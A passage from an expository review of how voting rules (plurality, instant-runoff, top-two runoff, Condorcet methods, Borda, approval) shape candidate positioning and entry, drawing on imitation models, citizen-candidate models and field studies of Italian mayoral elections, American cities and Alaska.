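The split between four and five candidates holds under most changes to the model. It holds approximately if a small share of candidates choose their positions at random. With three candidates, if 1 per cent of candidates do this, at most 3 per cent of winners in the long run come from outside any given interval around the centre.

In simulations, Tomlinson and colleagues also changed the distribution of voters, let candidates copy winners from two or three generations back, and mixed elections of different sizes. Positions still converged when most elections had fewer than five candidates. Small copying errors made little difference, but larger ones could produce a single central cluster even with six candidates.

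When candidates copy runners-up as well as winners, positions in contests with three or four candidates form two clusters instead of converging. This is because, when all the candidates are between 1/4 and 3/4, the leftmost and rightmost take the top two places, so others copy a central candidate only if all its rivals are on one side. With three candidates, the chance of this is 1/2, while the average chance of finishing in the top two is 2/3. The factor per generation is the ratio of these chances, 3/4, compared with 3/2 when candidates copy only winners. With four candidates, the factor drops from 1 to 1/2.

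The model's prediction of convergence in a three-candidate race holds only if politicians planning to run ignore every candidate who finished a strong second. That is a serious weakness, because a candidate who narrowly loses may seem worth imitating.

The same voting rule can also lead to different final positions, depending on where candidates start. Under a left–right split, if nearly all candidates start at the centre, exactly 0.5, the few elsewhere almost always lose. With five candidates per election, a starting share of about 87 per cent at the centre is enough for the rest to move there too.

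### Imitation under IRV and Condorcet methods

Tomlinson and colleagues analyse only plurality voting and suggest instant-runoff voting, runoffs and Borda for later work. Without results for other rules, the model can't show how replacing plurality would change outcomes.

Their argument about the centre does apply to IRV if all the candidates start between 1/4 and 3/4. Anyone with rivals on both sides has less than a quarter of the vote, and the two outermost candidates each have more. IRV therefore eliminates everyone between them and elects whichever of the two is closer to the centre. A candidate at the exact centre again wins only if all the rivals are on one side, so the factors in the table are the same for IRV as for plurality.

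For five candidates, we can follow the process to its end. The winner is outside the interval from x to 1 − x only if both outermost candidates are. If p is the share of candidates to the left of x, the next generation's share is

p⁵ + 1/2 − (1 − p)⁵ + (1 − 2p)⁵/2.

This is larger than p when p is between about 0.173 and 0.5, and smaller when p is below 0.173. Candidates therefore disappear from both the centre and the edges. If they start evenly spread from 1/4 to 3/4, they gather at about 0.34 and 0.66. Under plurality, the same start leaves no candidates between those two points. IRV's winners therefore end up at least as close to the centre as plurality's, but neither rule brings winners to the centre.

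Under a Condorcet method, positions converge to the centre however many candidates run. The method elects the candidate closest to the centre, so the winner is outside an interval around the centre only if all k candidates are. The share of candidates outside the interval is therefore raised to the power k each time. More candidates make convergence faster, whereas under plurality and IRV too many prevent it.

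### Which fixed-position results survive?

Like equilibria, these models still depend on counts made with candidate positions fixed, but the positions that matter are different. An average over random draws describes only the first generation of imitators, or candidates who reason at level 0. With three candidates, IRV's Condorcet efficiency in that first generation is almost 20 points higher than plurality's. At level 1 the two rules don't differ, because every candidate is at the centre.

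The size of IRV's advantage in random-draw studies therefore depends on candidates not having learned much. The direction of the advantage depends on this less, since plurality never elects a more central candidate than IRV in the cases worked out here. However, these cases are few, and all have evenly spread voters.

Learning may also be slow enough for early generations to matter. One generation is an election cycle, so ten generations of House of Representatives elections would take 20 years. The model probably makes learning too easy, because all its elections have the same voters. In practice, a platform that wins in a liberal district may lose in a conservative one, and a candidate has only a few comparable districts to learn from.

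Theorems that cover every set of positions don't depend on how fast candidates learn, and they are more useful if winners keep their platforms, as Bendor and colleagues assume. Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and rank every candidate, and the incumbent always runs again from the same position. Under IRV, once a candidate between 1/6 and 5/6 wins, every later winner is also in that zone, because there is always an incumbent in it. If the incumbent is outside the zone, no later winner can be further from the centre. This holds whether challengers search, copy or choose at random. Under plurality, an incumbent at 0.75 loses to a challenger at 0.15, which is outside the zone, if a third candidate enters at 0.85.

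## When candidates respond to the rule

The newcomer at 0.85 had a good reason to stay out of that race, because entering it made the rival on the far side of the line win. Under IRV, the incumbent would have won either way. Potential candidates who understand this may run under one rule but not the other. If they do, a comparison of the two rules with the same three candidates describes a contest that would never take place under one of them.

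### Entering and leaving without moving

The smallest change to the fixed-position assumption is to let candidates enter or leave a race while keeping their positions. In *Strategic Voting and Nomination*, Green-Armytage (2014) simulated elections under eight rules and estimated how often a candidate who could not win would get a winner they preferred by entering or leaving. Such candidates most often had reason to leave under plurality and to enter under Borda.

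For three candidates drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 1, with evenly spread voters, the figures for withdrawal follow from the Condorcet efficiencies given earlier. A Condorcet winner at either end of the line-up has a majority of first choices and wins under any of these rules. A Condorcet winner who loses is therefore always the middle candidate, and the actual winner is at one end. The candidate at the other end prefers the middle candidate to the winner, and could make the middle candidate win by withdrawing.

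| Rule | Condorcet efficiency | Elections in which a loser has reason to withdraw |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | 61.1% | 38.9% |
| IRV | 80.6% | 19.4% |
| Any Condorcet method | 100% | None |

If every such loser withdrew, plurality and IRV would both elect the Condorcet winner every time, and IRV's 20-point advantage would disappear. Candidates would have to foresee the result and give up their own campaigns, which is a lot to expect. But parties remove some of these losers by agreeing on a single nominee, and they have the most reason to do so under plurality. A fixed-position comparison leaves this out, so it tends to make plurality look worse than it would be in practice.

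Borda's problem is that a candidate can win because an ally enters the race. Suppose a candidate at 0.45 beats one at 0.6 with 52.5% of the vote. If an ally of the losing candidate then enters at 0.61, the candidate at 0.6 wins. The Borda scores per voter are 1.055 for the candidate at 0.45, 1.08 for the one at 0.6 and 0.865 for the ally. The ally has no chance of winning, but voters on the right can now rank two candidates above the one at 0.45. Under plurality, IRV and Condorcet methods, the candidate at 0.45 still wins.

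### Citizens who decide whether to run

In the citizen-candidate model, the only decision is whether to run. In *A Model of Political Competition with Citizen-Candidates*, Osborne and Slivinski (1996) assume that any citizen may run, and that the winner carries out their own favourite policy because nobody would believe a promise to do anything else. Running costs c, and winning brings a benefit b on top of the chance to set policy. Every citizen, candidate or not, loses an amount equal to the distance between their own favourite policy and the winner's.

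The voting rule affects candidates' positions in this model by affecting who runs, even though nobody chooses a platform. Suppose exactly two people run, and let m be the median voter's position.

1. The two candidates tie, because a certain loser would save the cost by dropping out. They therefore stand at equal distances from the median, at m − e and m + e.
2. Neither wants to withdraw. Staying in gives an even chance of b and an even chance of living with a policy 2e away, at a cost of c. Withdrawing makes the distant policy certain. Staying is worthwhile if e is at least c − b/2.
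3. Nobody else wants to enter. The further apart the two candidates are, the easier it is for somebody between them to win.

The voting rule matters at the third step. If voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1, anyone who enters between the two candidates gets a vote share of e, which is half the gap between them. Under plurality, the entrant must beat both candidates, which is possible only if e is more than 1/3. Under a runoff between the top two, the entrant has to overtake only one of them and then wins the second round by being closer to the median. An entrant just inside the right-hand candidate leaves that candidate with about 1/2 − e of the vote, so entry succeeds whenever e is more than 1/4.

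If two candidates stand at 0.2 and 0.8 and a third enters at 0.75, the first-round shares are 0.475, 0.30 and 0.225, from left to right. The candidate at 0.2 wins under plurality. Under a runoff, the candidate at 0.8 is eliminated and the entrant wins with 0.525 of the vote. The original two candidates are safe from challengers under plurality but not under a runoff.

Osborne and Slivinski did not study IRV, but with three candidates it gives the same result as a top-two runoff, so the limit of 1/4 applies to IRV as well. Under a Condorcet method, a citizen at the median can beat any pair of candidates who stand apart. The gain from doing so is b − c + e, which the condition in the second step makes positive. No such pair can last. If the benefit of winning is between two and three times the cost of running, the two-candidate equilibria for evenly spread voters are:

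| Rule | Where the two candidates can stand | Furthest the winner can be from the median |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Apart, at most at 1/6 and 5/6 | 1/3 |
| Top-two runoff or IRV | Together at 1/2, or apart, at most at 1/4 and 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Any Condorcet method | Together at 1/2 | 0 |

Fixed-position comparisons give the same order, but for a different reason. With only two candidates on the ballot, every rule in the table elects the same one, so recounting the votes under each rule would show no direct effect. The whole difference comes from challengers who don't run but could win if the two candidates were further apart.

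The table gives limits, not predictions. Two candidates at 0.45 and 0.55 are also in equilibrium under plurality, and the model gives no reason to expect the widest pair rather than the narrowest. Switching from plurality to IRV rules out the most extreme pairs but might leave a moderate pair unchanged.

There can be an exception to this order when voters are distributed asymmetrically. Under plurality, a citizen who can't win may still enter to tip a tie towards whichever candidate is closer to them, and this threat can force a widely separated pair closer together. In a runoff, an entrant who finishes third changes nothing, so the maximum distance between the two candidates can be larger than under plurality. Osborne and Slivinski show that this does not happen when voters are distributed symmetrically around a single peak.

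Under plurality rule, the same motive can produce an equilibrium with three candidates, one of whom is certain to lose and runs only to stop the rival whose position is further from their own from winning. Ross Perot's 1992 presidential campaign has been suggested as a possible case, since its intensity seemed to rise with George Bush's chances. No equilibrium of this kind exists under a runoff.

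### Giving voters more than one vote

In the models described so far, accounting for candidate entry leaves the ranking of rules unchanged. In *Multiple Votes, Multiple Candidacies and Polarization*, Dellis and Oak (2013) use the same kind of model to compare plurality with rules that give each voter several votes, and find a case in which accounting for entry reverses the ranking.

When the set of candidates is fixed, giving each voter more votes helps the centre. If a left, a moderate and a right candidate stand and everybody must vote for two, left-wing and right-wing voters all give their second vote to the moderate, who wins with a vote from every voter. Cox's work on candidates who share a position also suggested that extra votes help the centre.

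In Dellis and Oak's example, a community chooses a tax rate between 0 and 100 per cent. Voters' preferred rates are twice as dense between 40 and 60 per cent as elsewhere. Of the six potential candidates, two favour 50 per cent, two favour the same low rate, and two favour a high rate equally far from 50. Running has a small cost, and nobody runs unless doing so might lead to a policy they prefer.

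1. Under plurality, one low-tax and one high-tax candidate run. A second low-tax candidate would split the low-tax vote and hand victory to the other side.
2. If everyone must cast two votes, a second low-tax candidate helps. Low-tax voters can support both. High-tax voters have only one candidate of their own and have to give their other vote to one of the two low-tax candidates. Each low-tax candidate then has votes from three-quarters of the electorate, and the high-tax candidate from half.
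3. The high-tax side therefore also runs two candidates, and the sides are level again.
4. A moderate who now enters gets no second votes from either wing, because voters on each wing have two candidates of their own. Voters near the centre give one vote to the moderate and the other to a candidate on their side.

The extra votes that should have gone to the moderate go to the extra candidates. The following table works out the percentage of voters who support the moderate and each of the rivals, for two possible pairs of tax rates:

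| Rule and candidates | Rivals at 35 and 65 per cent | Rivals at 26 and 74 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality, one rival on each side | Moderate 25.0, rivals 37.5: moderate loses | Moderate 36.7, rivals 31.7: moderate wins |
| Two votes, one rival on each side | Moderate 100, rivals 50: moderate wins | Moderate 100, rivals 50: moderate wins |
| Two votes, two rivals on each side | Moderate 25.0, rivals 43.8: moderate loses | Moderate 36.7, rivals 40.8: moderate loses |

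A fixed-position comparison uses the first two rows, where a second vote never hurts the moderate and sometimes helps. Once the wings respond by running more candidates, the first row should be compared with the third. With rivals at 35 and 65 per cent, the second vote makes no difference to the moderate. With rivals at 26 and 74 per cent, the moderate would win if voters had one vote each but lose if they had two, and so doesn't run in the second case. In this example, plurality can sustain tax rates between 30 and 70 per cent, and giving each voter two votes widens the range to between 22 and 78.

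The reversal depends on each wing having enough people willing to run. If only one person on each side would stand, the third row cannot occur and the fixed-position conclusion holds again. Dellis and Oak prove more generally that rules requiring every voter to cast the same number of votes support more polarisation than plurality when each position has at least that many potential candidates, and less when it has fewer. The result also holds if candidates enjoy holding office, provided that the benefit is less than twice the cost of running.

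When candidates respond to the rule, the comparison between voting rules is more sensitive to how people vote. Dellis and Oak first assume that voters are sincere, meaning they never support a candidate without also supporting everyone they like better. Approval voting then supports more polarised outcomes than plurality, and plurality more than antiplurality. But a sincere voter under approval voting can approve one candidate or several, and the result for approval voting relies on left-wing and right-wing voters not approving the moderate. If voters instead approve everyone they like better than the average candidate, approval voting supports less polarisation than plurality.

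The order changes again when voters are strategic. Plurality and antiplurality then allow equally polarised outcomes, and approval allows less polarised ones. Under plurality, voters may abandon a moderate they expect to lose, so nothing limits how far apart the two main candidates can stand. Under approval, voters can support a moderate while still supporting a favourite, so a moderate can enter and win if the other candidates are too extreme.

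Dellis and Oak say that only evidence can settle which kind of voting is realistic. For now, their work undermines the confident claim that approval voting would moderate politics, but it doesn't establish the opposite. It also gives the clearest proof that a ranking of voting rules based on a given set of candidates can fail. In their example, adding two like-minded candidates makes the ranking fail, even though no candidate changes position.

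IRV doesn't have this weakness. If two candidates share a position, one is eliminated and their votes transfer to the other, so a second candidate at that position bears the cost of running and gains nothing. Dellis and Oak therefore find at most one candidate at each position, and prove that IRV allows no more polarisation than plurality does.

They also find that when voters are symmetric, IRV and plurality support the same range, which seems to contradict the limits of 1/4 and 1/3 above. The results differ because their model allows a challenger only at the exact median. With symmetric voters, such a challenger takes equal numbers of votes from the two rivals and so overtakes both or neither. Osborne and Slivinski let anybody run, including the citizen at 0.75 who overtakes only the nearer rival. IRV's advantage here depends on slightly off-centre people being available to run, which is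 reasonable to expect in a real electorate.

### A moderate who looks for a winning position

Atkinson and Ganz combine both kinds of response in their 2023 model of IRV, starting with who runs. They argue that under plurality, voters avoid wasting their votes on a moderate, so the choice is effectively between two partisans. IRV might bring the moderate into the race, so the fair comparison is between a plurality election with two candidates and an IRV election with three.

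This changes the size of IRV's effect a good deal. Suppose voters are evenly spread, one partisan comes at random from each half of the line, and the moderate stands at 0.5. The winner's average distance from the median is then:

| Election | Average distance |
|---|---|
| Two partisans only | 0.167 |
| Two partisans and the moderate, plurality | 0.106 |
| Two partisans and the moderate, IRV | 0.074 |

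When all three candidates run under both rules, the winner is 0.032 closer to the median under IRV. If the switch to IRV also leads the moderate to enter the race, the winner is 0.093 closer, nearly three times as much. Here the fixed-position comparison gets the direction of the effect right but understates its size.

Atkinson and Ganz find that this benefit shrinks as voters polarise. They draw the voters on each side from a bell curve cut off at the median, then move the two curves apart. When the curves are close together, IRV with a moderate does much better than a contest between two partisans. As they separate, fewer voters rank the moderate first, and beyond a certain point the moderate is almost always eliminated after the first count. IRV then elects the same partisan who would have won without the moderate, so the gain disappears when a moderate winner would make the most difference.

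A moderate who can't win from the median might do better from another position. Atkinson and Ganz let the moderate choose a position after seeing where the two partisans stand. The moderate aims to win from as close to the median as possible.

Suppose voters are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the partisans stand at 0.2 and 0.82. A moderate at 0.5 gets 0.31 of first choices, while the left-wing partisan gets 0.35 and the right-wing one 0.34, so the moderate is eliminated first. The moderate's share is 0.31 anywhere between the partisans, but moving right takes votes from the right-wing partisan and gives votes to the left-wing one. If the moderate stands at 0.57, the left-wing partisan gets 0.385 and the right-wing one 0.305. The right-wing partisan is now eliminated first, and the moderate wins the final count with 0.615, having moved away from the median and towards the rival who was easier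 to eliminate.

Sometimes the moderate can't win from any position between the partisans. If the partisans stand at 0.3 and 0.75, the moderate gets 0.225 of the vote anywhere between them. The left-wing partisan gets at least 0.30 and the right-wing one at least 0.25, so the moderate always comes last. When a winning position exists, it moves further from the median as the two halves of the electorate move apart or spread out. Strategic moderates therefore make extreme winners less common under IRV but can't always prevent them.

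The result depends on only the moderate moving. In the example with a moderate at 0.57, the right-wing partisan could respond by moving from 0.82 to 0.75. The first-choice shares would then be 0.385, 0.275 and 0.34, the moderate would be eliminated, and the right-wing partisan would beat the left-wing one by 0.525 to 0.475. The winner would be 0.25 from the median, compared with 0.07 if only the moderate moved and 0.30 for the original winner at 0.2. Competition would therefore still help, but by less. Finding where these moves would end requires a model in which partisans also respond.

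Atkinson and Ganz also consider polarisation on one side only. If right-wing voters become more extreme, fewer of them rank the moderate first, so the moderate is eliminated more often. The final count is then between two partisans, and the left-wing one is usually closer to the median. IRV therefore tends to favour the less extreme party, and its average winner moves to the left as the right becomes more extreme. This assumes that a party whose supporters become more extreme will nominate more extreme candidates even if it keeps losing, although a party that wanted to win would have a strong reason to stop.

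### Appealing to the base or to the centre

In all these models everyone votes, and under IRV everyone ranks all the candidates. Dropping these assumptions can make IRV the more polarising rule. Buisseret and Prato (2022), in *Politics Transformed?*, study three candidates. A and B compete for the same majority of voters, while C has a fixed position and the largest group of loyal supporters. A has a larger base than B, and a group of moderates could end up preferring either of them. A and B each decide whether to appeal to their base or to the moderates. People stay at home if they don't like any candidate enough, and under IRV voters rank only the candidates they like enough.

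Some invented numbers show why the rule matters. Let C have 36 loyal supporters, A 28 and B 7, with 29 moderates. Suppose 90 per cent of a base votes if its candidate appeals to it and 70 per cent if not. For moderates the figures are 60 and 40 per cent. All the moderates will prefer the same candidate, but nobody knows which one in advance. B appeals to the moderates. The first-choice votes are then:

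| | A appeals to the base | A appeals to the moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Moderates prefer A | A 36.8, B 4.9, C 32.4 | A 37.0, B 4.9, C 32.4 |
| Moderates prefer B | A 25.2, B 22.3, C 32.4 | A 19.6, B 22.3, C 32.4 |

Under plurality, A wins if the moderates prefer A and loses otherwise, whichever appeal A makes. The sensible choice is therefore to appeal to the moderates, which makes them as likely as possible to prefer A.

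Under IRV, A does better by appealing to the base, because A can then lose the moderates to B and still win. B comes last and is eliminated, and A overtakes C as long as about a third of B's voters ranked A second. If A appeals to the moderates instead and they still prefer B, A comes last. A's most urgent problem is now to finish ahead of B rather than to beat C, and A's loyal supporters are enough for that.

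Buisseret and Prato find that IRV can push A away from the centre in this way when B's base is small. This is more likely when moderates are reluctant to vote and loyal supporters are strongly attached to their own candidate, conditions that many reformers see as reasons to adopt IRV. B's incentive to moderate is at least as strong under IRV as under plurality, and sometimes stronger. When both bases are large, the only equilibrium under IRV has A and B choosing their platforms at random, so the model predicts a range of platforms instead of a single pair.

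This result depends on turnout. Buisseret and Prato point out that earlier models in which everyone votes and ranks every candidate can't capture the choice between mobilising a base and winning over moderates. They cite one such model, by Dellis, Gauthier-Belzile and Oak, in which IRV keeps polarisation lower than plurality does because a centrist entrant only has to avoid coming last. The result also depends on C being unable to move. If C could appeal to moderates as well, A might not be able to count on their second choices.

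A more polarised platform doesn't always mean a worse winner. In the lower left cell of the table, plurality elects C, whom most voters oppose, while IRV can elect A on a platform aimed at the base. But in a later version, *Electoral Competition, Turnout, and Ranked Choice Voting*, Buisseret and Prato (2023) also find that IRV may make it more likely that the winner is somebody who would lose a two-way vote against every rival. With fixed candidates and complete rankings, this can't happen under IRV for any set of positions, because the winner has to beat the last remaining opponent. That guarantee can fail once turnout and incomplete rankings depend on what candidates do.

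### Candidates who want second choices

Some scholars of ethnically divided societies have long argued that candidates will moderate to win second choices. Atsusaka and Landsman (2025), in *When Does Ranked-Choice Voting Reduce Polarization?*, simulate candidates who adjust their positions to win more votes in such societies. They find that IRV may reduce ideological polarisation among candidates more than plurality does, across different kinds of electorates. It may also lead more voters to support candidates from outside their own group, especially when candidates try to maximise their combined first, second and third choices.

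Atsusaka and Landsman present this as contributing to a dispute between two schools. One, associated with Donald Horowitz and Benjamin Reilly, holds that candidates who need a majority must seek lower preferences from voters in other groups and will therefore avoid extreme positions. The other, associated with Jon Fraenkel and Bernard Grofman, replies that this often won't happen.

The results of these simulations depend heavily on what candidates are trying to maximise. If three candidates each want as many first and second choices as possible, they are trying to avoid last places, as candidates do under antiplurality. By Cox's limit, all three can then stand together in the middle third of the electorate, so this aim would draw them towards the centre.

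Under IRV, a candidate who comes last in the first count is eliminated, even if they are everyone's second choice. Candidate A in Buisseret and Prato's model takes this into account and puts surviving the first count ahead of other goals, while candidates in the other model simply collect preferences. The two models give different results for IRV largely because of this difference. Which one better describes real campaigns depends on how strategists think.

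### Places that changed their rule

In field studies, researchers don't have to choose between these models, because real candidates have already responded to the rules. Researchers can compare places with different rules, or the same place before and after a reform, but the result combines the direct effect with the positioning effect. Separating the two also requires knowing where all the candidates, including those who lost, stood under each rule and how the same votes would have counted under the other rule, and few studies have all of this information.

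Italy provides a natural experiment on runoffs because cities with more than 15,000 inhabitants elect their mayors in two rounds, while smaller ones use a single round of plurality. *Moderating Political Extremism* (Bordignon, Nannicini and Tabellini, 2016) compares cities just above and just below that threshold. A city of 15,100 people should be much like one of 14,900 in other respects, so a sudden difference at the threshold probably comes from the voting rule.

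"Moderating Political Extremism" finds that more candidates ran for mayor under a runoff system than in single-round elections, and that policy was less volatile. It attributes this to bargaining between parties. In a single round, a moderate party often needs an alliance with extremists to win, and the extremists can demand policies in return. With a runoff, the moderates can run alone in the first round and collect many of the extremists' votes in the second without making a deal.

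This is good evidence that the rule changes the field of candidates, and that a runoff can have a moderating effect overall. It doesn't show how much of that effect comes from how the votes are counted. An analyst who took the candidates from a single-round city and recounted their votes as a runoff would miss the main mechanism, because the alliances would already have formed. The evidence also concerns two-round elections, whereas IRV has no interval between rounds in which parties can bargain or voters can reconsider. Its effect on alliances might still be similar.

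The best evidence from American cities shows little change under IRV. Vishwanath (2025), in *The Effects of Ranked Choice Voting on Substantive Representation*, tested whether adopting IRV altered city finances or the ideological make-up of city councils, or brought either closer to public opinion. The tests did not support any of these effects. Vishwanath also used council votes to estimate the positions of members who served both before and after the reform. Their positions did not change, and neither did the relationship between a district's opinion and its council member's ideology.

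The test on continuing members is the most informative because it comes close to isolating part of the positioning effect. The members are the same people before and after, so a change in how they vote can't come from the new rule electing different people. Their voting did not change, which agrees with what Lee and colleagues found about members of Congress and supports the citizen-candidate assumption that politicians do what they already wanted to do. But the test covers only members who kept their seats, and they had the least reason to change. Losing candidates might have changed their positions, and people who would not have run under the old rule might have entered.

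Colner (2025), in *Running Towards Rankings*, studied candidate entry in local elections. IRV immediately increased the number of candidates, but the increase faded, and most of the extra candidates had little chance of winning. Colner found no measurable effect on the share of candidates who were women or who were not white. This is some evidence against the hope that IRV will bring strong moderates into races they used to avoid, at least in city politics. Weak entrants can still matter if they take first-choice votes from a centrist candidate, but under IRV most of those votes return to the centrist when the entrant is eliminated.

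Together, the two studies suggest that candidates in American cities have responded little to IRV. If so, the direct effect, which fixed-position comparisons measure, should make up most of the total effect. But Vishwanath found no total effect on councils, so the direct effect must also have been small, or something offset it. The large advantage IRV has over plurality in simulations with random candidates is not visible in who governs these cities.

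Several factors could explain this. Many city races have a clear favourite who would win under any rule. Some cities, including San Francisco, adopted IRV in place of separate runoff elections, and the two rules usually elect the same candidate. City councils also decide fewer of the questions that divide left from right nationally, which makes ideological change harder to detect. And failing to find an effect doesn't show that there is none, especially when only a modest number of cities have made the change.

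Alaska is a more demanding test because its elections are partisan and its state legislature deals with a wide range of issues. In *Assessing Alaska's Top-4 Primary and Ranked Choice Voting Electoral Reform*, Reilly, Wright and Lublin look for signs of more moderate winners and policy. Any change they observe has at least two possible causes, because Alaska introduced the new primary and IRV together, and in Welch's model abolishing party primaries can moderate candidates by itself.

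In the August 2022 House race, plurality and IRV elect the same candidate from the ballots cast, so any effect of the reform on who won must have come from the longer list of finalists or from how the candidates campaigned. Another state that adopted IRV but kept its party primaries would have no reason to expect the same result.
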